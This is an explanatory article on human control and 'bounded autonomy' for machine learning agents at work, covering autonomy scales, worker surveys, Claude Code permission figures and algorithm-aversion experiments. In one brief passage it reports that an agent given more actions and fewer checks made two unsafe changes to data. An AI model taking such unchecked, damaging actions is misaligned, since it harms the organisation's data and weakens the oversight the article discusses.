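# Human control and bounded autonomy for machine learning systems in organisations

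## What autonomy and human control mean for a learning system at work

Human control of a machine learning system is people's ability to set what the system does and to change or stop it, with their decisions taking effect in time. When an organisation uses software to sort cases or carry out tasks, such as scoring loan applications at a bank or answering complaints at a shop, someone must decide what the software may do alone, when it must hand a case to a person, and who is responsible for the result. Much of the vocabulary predates current systems, and engineers developed some of it in the 1970s for remotely operated undersea machines.

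### Software that learns and software that acts

A programmer writing rule-based software for a shop might tell it to pay a refund if the item came back within 30 days and cost less than £50. If the software pays a refund wrongly, somebody can find the line that caused the error and correct it. A tester can also check the time limit by trying one claim on day 30 and another on day 31.

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from data and feedback instead. The shop collects, say, 40,000 old claims and the staff's decision on each. Each decision is a label, the answer the system learns from. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the system's outputs mostly agree with the labels. The trained system can handle free-text complaints and photographs, which nobody could cover with written rules, but it contains no written rule for when to pay.

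This makes its errors hard to list in advance. The tester has no branches of code to check one by one, and customers can word a complaint in more ways than anyone could try. The weights may also depend on a pattern that held in the old claims for an irrelevant reason. If staff were generous every December, the system may pay more readily when a message mentions a gift, and no one would think to test for that. Testing the system on old claims kept out of training gives an error rate, often a low one. That rate estimates how often the system will be wrong on similar claims, but it gives little idea of which claims it will get wrong, or of how it will handle claims about a product that did not exist when training ended.

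A system that only sorts claims into "pay" and "refuse" is a classifier, while an agent carries out multi-step tasks by acting through other software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents in its glossary by their repeated cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. A refund agent might look up the order, ask the customer for a photograph, find it too blurred, ask again, then issue the payment. Each request the agent makes to other software is a tool call, and its action space is everything it can reach through its tools and permissions. An agent's wrong step changes a record that later steps build on, whereas a classifier's wrong answer has no effect until something acts on it.

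Errors also become harder to define. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests judging an agent's decision relative to the information, time and resources available when the agent made it. By that standard, an agent that pays a refund on a convincing forged receipt may have made a correct decision with a bad result. There is also no agreement on which systems count as agents. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces complaints about the missing definition back to the 1990s and proposes describing systems by their degree of "agenticness". For control, a system's action space matters more than whether it is called an agent.

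### Autonomy, authority, control and oversight

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding or confirming each step. The word used to imply less than it does now. In factory automation, according to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), "autonomous" meant that a machine had some flexibility in how it reached a goal, unlike an assembly line, where engineers had fixed both the goal and every movement. By 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings were describing agents that operate without direct human intervention and have some control over their own actions, a definition reprinted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025).

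Authority is the right to make a decision final. Oversight is the watching, checking and intervening by which people control a running system. The refund system shows how much these can differ, even though people often use the words interchangeably. The shop could set up the system in any of four ways.

| Setting | What the system does | What the employee does | Who makes the refund final |
|---|---|---|---|
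| Draft | Reads the claim and recommends an answer | Decides, then pays | The employee |
| Decide | Reads the claim, settles the amount, prepares the payment | Confirms or refuses before money moves | The employee |
| Pay | Pays after a short delay, with each payment on a live screen | Watches, and can stop a payment during the delay | The system, unless the employee steps in |
| Pay and report | Pays, then sends a summary each evening | Reads the summary and may try to recover money | The system |

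In the "decide" setting, the system does all the work, including reading the order history and calculating the amount, but no refund goes out until the employee confirms it. The system has high autonomy over the work, while authority over refunds stays with the employee. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the same split in robots, which may plan their own routes yet need authorisation before a safety-critical movement.

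Conversely, a person can have formal control but little control in practice. Suppose the employee who confirms refunds sees only a name and an amount, has eight seconds per claim, and needs a manager's permission to refuse. This person formally has the final say over every refund, but a machine that always pressed "confirm" would send out the same refunds. Or suppose the live screen in the "pay" setting lags, so that each payment appears only after the bank has settled it, when the employee can no longer stop it. *Dependent autonomy*, a 2026 study of healthcare managers, distinguishes the decision rights that an organisation formally allocates from the practical scope to use them. That scope depends on such things as information, resources and other people's cooperation, which a person who approves refunds also needs.

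A person can also control a system without watching it work. The head of customer service caps refunds at £50 and can switch the system off, but may never look at a claim.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three stock phrases describe people's role in relation to a running system. The "loop" in these phrases is the cycle in which the system takes in a case, produces an answer and acts.

With a human in the loop, as in the "draft" and "decide" settings, each case waits for a person, so the system can go no faster than the people handling its cases. With a human on the loop, as in the "pay" setting, the system goes ahead while a person watches and can intervene. This is much faster, but it depends on the person noticing a bad case before the delay runs out. People use both phrases loosely, so it helps to ask what happens to a case when the person does nothing. The person is in the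 loop if the case waits, and on the loop at most if it goes through.

A human in command decides whether and how the organisation uses the system, including on which products, up to what amount, and whether it should still be running next month. This role is different in kind from the other two, and a person can hold it with either of them or alone. For example, clerks in a branch office may be in the loop because they confirm every refund, but they are not in command if head office bought the system and nobody in the branch can adjust it or turn it off.

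### Two scales of autonomy

The best-known scale comes from a 1978 report on undersea vehicles by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. In outline, its ten levels are these:

1. The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take.
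5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and must tell the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it judges that the person should know.
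10. The computer also judges whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

The refund settings fall at levels 3, 5, 6 and 7. Above level 6 nobody can prevent an action, and the levels differ mostly in what the person finds out afterwards. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were a response to the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but the report was never intended to provide it.

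*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who plans and carries out tasks alongside the agent and can take over its work at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and direction but who may be unable to take over or edit the output directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password or an action that needs sign-off. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. The Human Agency Scale, used in surveys of workers, also grades human involvement.

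Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels of autonomy with a user who wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, where the user is a consultant, the agent might ask what the report should achieve. The level 4 agent picks a format itself and asks the user, now an approver, to confirm it. The model, the tools and the computer are the same at every level. This illustrates the paper's main argument that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that a very capable agent can run at a low level if it must consult its user before each action.

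Their proposed test fits that argument less well. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds user involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level, and an agent that passes unaided counts as level 5. The test therefore measures how much help the agent needs, which is close to capability. It does not measure how much say the developer has left to the user, which is what an organisation would want to know.

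### What a single scale hides

Both scales assign a single level to a whole system, but a refund system seldom has the same level of autonomy at every step. It may fetch order records without telling anyone, interpret the complaint unaided, and wait for approval before it pays. The payment step would then rate level 5 of 10, and the record search would rate near the top. *Physical AI* notes that real systems can have different levels of autonomy in different parts of the same task. The level can also change while the system runs, for instance if a manager requires approval for every claim again during a wave of fraud.

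The scale also doesn't measure what an agent is able to do. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools extend or restrict its agency. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. The calculator agent is probably safer to leave unsupervised, although it ranks higher on the scale.

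Definitions of autonomy also differ in what the system is independent from. Feng and colleagues define it as independence from the user. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) measures independence from the rules set by a system's architects, and separately rates how far users can steer the system. A conventional program that pays refunds overnight by fixed rules, with nobody watching, needs no user involvement, so it would rank highest on an autonomy scale based on user involvement, but it ranks lowest on Händler's.

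Control need not fall as automation rises, although a single line suggests that it must. If a refund agent handles every claim alone but a supervisor can reverse its payments for 24 hours, people have more control than they would over a much simpler program that nobody can interrupt. A single line also leaves out how the human job changes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator, who usually remains responsible for abnormal conditions. With refunds, an employee would see only the unusual claims and would have lost the practice that ordinary ones gave.

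### Where "bounded autonomy" comes from

The phrase "bounded autonomy" has had several meanings, which seem to have arisen separately. An early use, perhaps not the first, is a robotics blog post titled *Bounded autonomy* (2007), which draws on a 1995 book by Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi. In this account, an agent's autonomy is bounded because it depends on resources and on the actions of other agents to reach its own goals. Nobody sets these bounds, and in that respect the idea resembles the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the observation that decision-makers have limited information, time and computing power and so settle for an answer that is good enough.

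In public administration, *The COVID-19 pandemic as a game changer for public administration and leadership* (Ansell, Sørensen and Torfing, 2021) uses "bounded autonomy" for a strategy that deliberately sets limits within which local actors adapt an overall plan to local conditions. Its example is the reopening of schools after lockdown, when municipalities, principals, teachers and parents worked out arrangements within national health regulations.

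Händler brought the term "bounded autonomy" to agents built on large language models and defined it rather strictly, as one of nine combinations of autonomy and user influence. The agents organise their own work within constraints that the architects built in and that users cannot adjust while the system runs. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a sense closer to the opposite, for an agent that does much of the work while people keep some involvement, oversight or the final say. Many of the 289 US adults surveyed for the paper described this arrangement in their own words when asked about tasks they might hand to an AI agent. The paper also divides delegation into execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, any of which a person might hand over without the rest.

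Industry has also adopted the phrase. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) cites the database company MongoDB, which recommends that agents progress through "graduated authority levels". In the paper's own small test, an agent working under limits completed 23 of 25 tasks. With more actions available, fewer checks and no pauses for confirmation, it completed 17 and made two unsafe changes to data. The result is evidence against the assumption that limits must make an agent less useful, although 25 tasks on one system cannot establish a general rule.

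Most of the recent uses of "bounded autonomy" share a workable definition, in which a system acts alone within stated limits and must stop or hand over when it reaches them. The shop might let its agent pay refunds of up to £50 on orders less than 60 days old, and require it to pass every other claim to an employee. Together, such limits form the system's envelope, which covers where it works, what it takes in, what it may do and what it is for. The definition does not specify who may change the limits. If the supplier set them and the shop cannot change them, the agent's autonomy is bounded, but the people who work beside it may still have very little control.

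## How much human control workers say they want, and what they do

In surveys, most people are willing to hand part of a task to a machine learning system, but far fewer would hand over all of it. Most of the questions are about who does the work and few are about who makes the result final, so the answers may not show a wish for human control. Usage figures for one coding agent show that many people choose not to check individual actions.

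### The WORKBank survey

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked US workers about the tasks in their jobs. They took the tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what each occupation involves, and kept those that people do on a computer at least monthly. Between January and May 2025, they recruited workers through the online platforms Prolific and Upwork, LinkedIn and flyers. After dropping occupations with fewer than ten participants, they had 1,500 workers in 104 occupations and ratings for 844 tasks. They named this dataset WORKBank.

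Participants first talked about their work in a short recorded interview, and then rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, they rated how much they would worry about losing the job to AI and how much they enjoyed the task. They were then asked "how much do you want an AI to do it for you", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), so they had two reasons against automation in mind when they answered. The average rating was still above 3 ("moderately"), which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude, on 46.1% of tasks. It was 4 or higher on only about 7% of tasks, and 2 or lower on about 6%.

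Automation appealed most to tax preparers, who gave an average rating of 5 to automating the scheduling of client appointments. Ticket agents gave 1.5 to tracing lost baggage, and editors gave 1.6 to writing text. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had a positive average rating. When people wanted automation, their most common reason was to free time for higher-value work, which they selected in 69% of cases. They wanted it somewhat less for tasks they enjoyed and for tasks where they feared for their jobs, but both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22).

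The survey is decent evidence that workers' desire for automation is moderate overall, but its ranking of individual tasks is poor evidence of which ones they would give up. In the study's statistical model, only about 5% of the variation in answers lay between tasks, after allowing for people's backgrounds and attitudes. Most of the rest was disagreement among people rating the same task. With roughly seven ratings per task, the typical sampling error in a task's average is about 0.4 points, which is larger than the typical real difference between tasks, about 0.26. The between-task share was 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had picked those tasks partly because their raters agreed, which was bound to raise the figure.

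### The Human Agency Scale

WORKBank also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which grades how much human involvement a task calls for:

- **H1:** the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- **H3:** the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
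- **H5:** the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers picked a level for each task. The 52 AI experts, who had all researched or built agents, also picked levels, based on their judgement of what the systems of the time could do. At least two experts rated each task.

Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. Workers chose a higher level than the experts did on 47.5% of tasks, and the same level on 26.9%. Financial examiners, for instance, mostly chose H4 where the experts chose H1. The workers' level was two steps higher on 16.4% of tasks, according to the Stanford SALT Lab project website, *Future of Work with AI Agents*. On about a quarter of tasks, the experts saw more need for people than the workers did. Aerospace engineers, for example, chose H3 where the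 experts chose H5.

Shao and colleagues expect this gap to cause friction as AI improves. The experts' ratings are a weak baseline, though, because agreement among them was only moderate (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and they were rating the systems of early 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since, so a panel today would probably choose lower levels. The survey can't show whether workers' preferences would have changed too.

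### A belief about the task, or a wish

A more basic problem with the scale is that it measures what workers believe about the task and about AI, rather than how much control they want. Workers were asked "how much of your collaboration would be needed to complete this task effectively". An accountant who expects the system to make mistakes in a ledger may answer "considerable" but wish less were needed. An illustrator who loves drawing may think an agent could do the work alone but not want it to.

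Shao and colleagues nevertheless describe the answers as the level workers desire. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put almost the same question to 202 US workers and 197 developers and also treats it as a measure of preference. WORKBank's follow-up question suggests that it is not. Workers who chose H3 or above could select from seven reasons, six of which described what the task requires, such as specialist knowledge or a quality check. The seventh mentioned high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control".

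If the answers are beliefs, the gap between workers and experts is at least partly a disagreement about what AI can do. The workers may have known less about AI than the experts, which the study acknowledges as a limitation, but they may also have known more about the job.

The scale also doesn't measure authority. The shop's refund agent in the "decide" setting needs very little human input, so it is at about H2, yet the employee makes the final decision. Someone who spends the day typing missing details into an agent's forms would be at H5 but might not make any decisions.

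The recorded interviews gave a better indication of what people wanted, because participants could raise whatever they liked when asked how they envisioned using AI in their daily work. About 28% voiced a fear, concern or other negative feeling. The researchers used a language model to sort these worries into themes. The published percentage for each theme is a share of this 28%, so the share of all participants is much smaller.

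| Worry | Share of workers who voiced concern | Approximate share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not accurate, capable or reliable enough | 45.0% | 13% |
| AI will replace my job | 23.0% | 6% |
| AI lacks human qualities | 16.3% | 5% |
| AI is of no use in my work | 15.6% | 4% |

The third theme combines the wish to keep making decisions with concerns about losing the "human touch" and creative control, so at most about one worker in twenty raised decision-making as a worry without prompting. That share is low, but people don't list everything they care about when asked an open question about their plans for AI.

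### A broader survey of AI users

In a survey run between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues asked more directly what people wanted. Each respondent saw nine scenarios, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Across all areas, 16.0% of answers were "none" and 15.0% were "the entire amount".

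For workplace tasks, only 11.1% of answers were "the entire amount", against 25.3% for communication and 21.1% for travel. The workplace average was 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "a moderate amount". People therefore showed little interest in full automation at work but were fairly open to partial automation. The five workplace scenarios were an odd mix of expense claims, job applications, hiring, checking computer logs for threats, and writing messages about matters such as pay. Respondents who had never done the task answered hypothetically.

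Respondents also rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust different parties to complete each task. Averaged over all nine areas, an AI agent alone scored 3.02, a human worker 3.41 and a team of the two 3.43. Respondents evidently valued having a person involved, although the ratings don't show what they thought that person should be able to do.

Trust was also the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. With the other factors in the model held constant, each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation. People also wanted more automation if they wanted the AI to lead, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money. Those who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" was associated with a drop of about 0.3 points, compared with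 a rise of about 1.9 for the same four-step change in trust.

Privacy concerns did not detectably predict how much people would delegate once the model included the other factors (a coefficient of 0.003), although people did worry about privacy, especially for personal finance and mental health. None of these results shows cause and effect. This caveat applies especially to trust, because saying that you would trust an agent to complete a task is nearly the same as saying that you would let it do the task.

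The survey also included a version of the "needed" question, which allows a rough check on the Human Agency Scale. If people who say a task needs a lot of collaboration mean that they want to keep the task, they should want less automation. After adjustment, there was no such relationship (coefficient 0.012, far from statistical significance). Wheeler and colleagues take this as support for separating collaboration from automation, but it fits equally well with the simpler view that the question measures a belief about the task. Either way, a high answer is weak evidence that someone objects to automation.

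### How many asked to keep the final say

Wheeler and colleagues, who use the term "bounded autonomy" loosely, report a preference for it based on 2,156 written answers to a question about how the AI should perform the task. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any.

Only 8.8% of answers explicitly kept review, approval, choice, override or the final decision for a person. In 66.2%, workers asked the AI to help or work alongside them, in 48.0% they asked it to carry out the task, and in 25.6% they asked for both. One of the paper's examples of assistance, "Help me check things and remind me", leaves open who decides. The answers support a widespread preference for bounded autonomy if any kind of human involvement counts, but they are much weaker evidence if the person must be able to refuse or change the result.

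Still, 8.8% probably understates the wish for a final say. The question did not mention oversight, and many people may have assumed they could reject a draft email or a travel plan. The survey also skipped this question for people who wanted no automation at all, and they may be the most attached to control. A single researcher coded the answers and discussed doubtful cases with the team. A better survey would describe an agent that can do the whole task and ask whether respondents want to approve its result, be able to reverse it, or neither.

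A 2025 Pew Research Center poll, which Wheeler and colleagues cite, came closer to this. A majority of US adults said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. This is a wish, but it concerns life in general and doesn't specify what kind of control.

The 289 respondents were also not a sample of workers. They had to have used AI before, 54% used language models at least daily, and 62% had a positive view of AI. By contrast, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two partner organisations which found that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly. The two questions differ, since Wheeler and colleagues asked about everyday life, but their respondents were clearly unusual. People with less experience of AI might want to delegate less, since prior use of AI for a task was associated with wanting more automation of that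 task.

### What users of a coding agent do

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it shows an approval prompt before it runs a command, and the user can allow the command once or tell the agent to stop prompting. Users can also write standing rules that allow certain commands without a prompt, or choose a "bypass" mode that turns the prompts off.

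Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Most of these rules were very broad. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% let the agent run anything through an interpreter such as Python. This is much the same permission, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

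62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This combined figure counts someone who clicked once the same as someone who never works with checks on. A quarter of interactive sessions (not users) started in bypass mode, and the rest started with some kind of check.

These users accept less checking than the survey answers might suggest, but they still exercised some control. They approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A plan describes the direction of the work in a few paragraphs, and a session may have only one, whereas permission prompts can come by the hundred and mostly concern routine commands. A user can therefore want a say over the plan and still find the prompts a nuisance. A developer who writes a narrow standing rule also exercises control, by deciding in advance what the agent may do, but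 a rule that allows any Python program hardly limits the agent.

Anthropic had its own reason to publish the figures, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check as the default. It interprets the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. Software development also suits loose settings, since developers can test code and usually undo a change. The experts in WORKBank counted computer programmers among the 16 occupations whose tasks AI could mostly do alone. A payroll clerk or a nurse might behave differently with the same settings, and the Claude Code figures don't show whether they would.

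Organisations, as well as individual workers, decide how much autonomy agents have. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reported on a survey by the programming website Stack Overflow of 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries. Use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security. The sample is small for so many countries and covers only the technology trade, but it includes people outside the United States, where all respondents to the other surveys lived.

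### Being managed by the system

All of these surveys treat the respondent as the person who decides how much work to hand to an AI. But for many workers, an AI sets their shifts or makes decisions that they must pass on. Wheeler and colleagues came closest to covering this situation when they asked how far an AI should lead a human-machine team. The average answer was 2.65 out of 5, between "a little" and "a moderate amount".

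Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers at their workplaces about systems they already used. The six doctors among them had AI that flagged findings or suggested diagnoses, but they made the final decisions themselves. They wanted help with checking, such as a warning when a scan differed from the images the system had learned from.

For the five bank workers, by contrast, software approved or refused each loan, and they told the customer the result. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one said. They wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different answer. Some also wanted to be able to correct the outcome, for example when a bankruptcy had followed a medical event that the system did not take into account.

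In the third group, AI set the work or made a recommendation that everyone was expected to follow. A recruiting director could go against the system's recommendation, but "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A crew member at a chain wondered why the same colleague was always assigned to the bar. Approving one day's rota would not have resolved this, because the complaint was about a pattern over weeks and the rule behind it. The crew had some informal control, since they followed the system while someone was checking and then went back to their own ways. A supply chain analyst objected to this because one person who ignores the system can disrupt everyone else's work.

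These interviews covered only 16 people, so they can show what kinds of control workers want but not how common each wish is. Each role also came from a single field, so the differences between roles may partly reflect differences between medicine, banking and management. Even so, the interviews reveal wishes that a question about delegating tasks would miss, including the wish to challenge a rule set by someone else.

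Workers may also lose freedom in their own jobs when AI takes over tasks they like. Ranjit and colleagues used an index built from patents to judge which tasks AI is most likely to affect, and found that these tended to be tasks workers associate with happiness and with freedom to decide how to do them. Workers rated 171 tasks, and a language model extended the ratings to 10,131, so most of the data is simulated. The result for freedom held when the researchers used only the human ratings. A worker with the final say over everything an agent produces could still have less control over the working day if approving the agent's output replaces work that left room for choice.

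## Why workers want control, and whether the reasons hold

Workers may want to keep control of a machine learning system for any of five reasons: the system makes mistakes that a person could correct, the worker has to answer for the result, making decisions is valuable in itself, skill and professional identity depend on doing the work, and control protects jobs and bargaining power. People often give several of these reasons at once, but only the first requires that the worker can improve on the system's answers.

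### The system makes mistakes that a person could correct

Every learning system is sometimes wrong, but that justifies giving workers control only if a person who can step in will correct more errors than they introduce.

Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments on "algorithms", which in this research means any forecasting formula, including simple statistical models. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many then chose the human even when they had seen the algorithm do better. Participants thought algorithms were more consistent but people were better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions to a rule. Anyone who believes this will want to be able to step in when a case looks unusual.

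Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens when people can adjust an algorithm's forecasts. In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three of the four groups had to choose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy.

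Only 32% of people chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. The groups that could change some forecasts or adjust them within limits were also more accurate.

This is good evidence that people want to be able to intervene, but it doesn't support the second premise. The groups that could make changes did better because more of their members used the model, and the researchers don't attribute the improvement to the changes. They also cite several older studies in which people often made algorithmic forecasts worse by adjusting them.

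### How little control it takes

Study 2 varied the size of the permitted adjustment. The task was the same, and 816 people took part online.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

The three groups that could make adjustments did not differ detectably in how many people chose the model, although a small difference is possible. Yet even moving every forecast by the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would cut the model's average error only from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, and most people did not use the full amount. According to the abstract of the version published in *Management Science* in 2018, participants wanted some control over the outcome, not greater control.

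A small power to intervene may therefore satisfy people without giving them much control. If the shop let its employees change each refund by up to £2, they might accept the refund system much more readily, but they still couldn't refuse a fraudulent claim for £50. This is convenient for an employer who wants staff to use a system, but it means that their satisfaction with their say over the system doesn't show that they have much control.

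The satisfaction seems to last at least a short time. In Study 3, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who could change the model's forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again, and people limited to changes of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit. But the most anyone could lose was a one-dollar bonus, and a nurse might be less satisfied with a limit on finding that the permitted adjustment was too small to prevent a serious error.

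The experiment on the size of the adjustment is Study 2 in the published version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, but Study 3 in the working paper, which has four studies instead of three. In the additional study, the working paper's Study 2, 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. As before, far more people chose the model when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts than when they could change nothing (77% against 47%). But this time the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because some people made large changes.

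The wish to intervene may not have much to do with machines, either. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use the forecasts of an earlier participant, who was not an expert, if they could change them.

### People who prefer the algorithm

In other experiments, people have favoured advice from algorithms over advice from people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and varied only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. On average they moved 45% of the way towards the estimate if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The estimate was an average of earlier guesses, so both descriptions were true. When Logg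 and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, the researchers expected people to favour human advice.

In a later experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Most chose the algorithm's, with 88% choosing it over another participant's estimate and 66% choosing it over their own. People were thus more reluctant to give up their own judgement than to pass over someone else's.

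The two sets of results conflict less than the terms "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues either showed people its errors or told them its average error. People who work with a system every day will see it fail, so the aversion results probably describe them better.

Professional experience also affects how people use advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them for the government, with 301 members of the public. The professionals made forecasts more often in their jobs, and they heavily discounted advice from both algorithms and people, which made them less accurate. A professional who rejects a system's answer may therefore reject most advice, including advice from people.

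Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human expert after giving them the same kinds of information about each. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75 for a hypothetical investment and 4.09 for one with real money. Neither differed detectably from the midpoint of 4. For choosing a romantic date, the average was 3.5, a slight preference for the human. They conclude that there is little evidence of a general aversion to algorithms, and cite recent work that questions whether one exists, including a 2025 meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, *Not all AI is created equal*.

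Many people will take a machine's advice, particularly before they have seen it fail, and still want to be able to change the result. A simple dislike of machines therefore probably doesn't explain why workers want control of a system.

### The worker answers for the result

Suppose a customer asks a shop employee why the refund system refused a claim. The employee has to justify the refusal but could not have prevented it. Most people would find this unfair, on the principle that nobody should have to answer for something they could not influence. So if employees must answer for refunds, it seems they should have some control over them.

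Lee and colleagues call this gap "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that the worker remains accountable for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved, partly or fully, to the system. They saw it most clearly among the bank staff they interviewed. One loan officer had dealt with two friends in very similar situations, and the system approved one and refused the other. The officer could not explain why and ended up apologising. The doctors, who had the final say, did not have this problem.

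The interviews are convincing evidence that the gap exists and that workers dislike it. They are weaker evidence of how much it harms them, because Lee and colleagues define accountability broadly, as having to justify a decision, explain it or absorb its consequences. That definition covers both explaining a refusal to an annoyed customer and losing a job over a bad loan, which is much worse.

The main difficulty for this argument is that an organisation can also close the gap by no longer holding the worker accountable, instead of giving the worker authority. The bank could tell customers that software made the decision, give them the reasons in writing, and send complaints to a team with the power to reopen the case. Much of what the bank staff asked for would fit this arrangement.

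Giving workers formal authority can make their position worse. If an employee has too little time or information to refuse a refund, having to sign every decision only makes the employee easier to blame. The argument from accountability therefore supports giving authority to whoever is held accountable, but it does not settle whether that should be the worker.

### Deciding has value in itself

Some people want to make a decision even when someone else would decide just as well. This is hard to measure because people who keep a decision usually also expect a better result from it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the two motives in an experiment with pairs. One member of each pair could keep the right to choose a project and the effort put into it, or hand that right to the other. That member stated the least effort from the partner that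 would make handing over acceptable. At that level, keeping the right and handing it over should have been equally attractive.

The researchers then turned each option into a lottery with the same prizes and chances but no decision to make, and asked the same people what each lottery was worth to them. Someone who cared only about the money would have valued the two equally. Most people put a higher value on the lottery that matched handing over the decision. In an invented example, a person who valued that lottery at £12 and the one that matched keeping the decision at £10 had been giving up £2 to stay in charge.

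Ferreira and colleagues (2024), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan to find out why people want control. They tested for desires for power, self-reliance and independence from others, and found that only self-reliance mattered significantly in either country. A worker who wants to be self-reliant would probably mind handing a decision to software, while one who mainly dislikes depending on other people might not.

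Experiments by Schaap and colleagues help to show the limits of the value people attach to deciding. Each option was an algorithm or an expert that either gave the participant the final say or acted without asking. In the hypothetical investment, having the final say over the algorithm raised its average rating from 3.49 to 3.99 on a seven-point scale, while raising its expected return from 3% to 21% added 2.4 points. When participants had a real £1 to invest, the expected return still had a large effect, but control had no detectable effect.

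In the dating experiment, by contrast, having the final say raised the algorithm's average rating by 1.7 points, more than the 1.3 points gained by improving the accuracy of the match from 75% to 95%. Schaap and colleagues suggest that people give control more weight where success is harder to define and a bad decision may threaten their identity. By the same reasoning, an art director might hold on to decisions that a payroll clerk would happily give up. But the benefits also differed between the experiments, and a sevenfold increase in return is a very strong reason to give up control. The samples were also fairly small, with 211, 210 and 210 participants. These add up to 631, although the abstract gives a total of 841.

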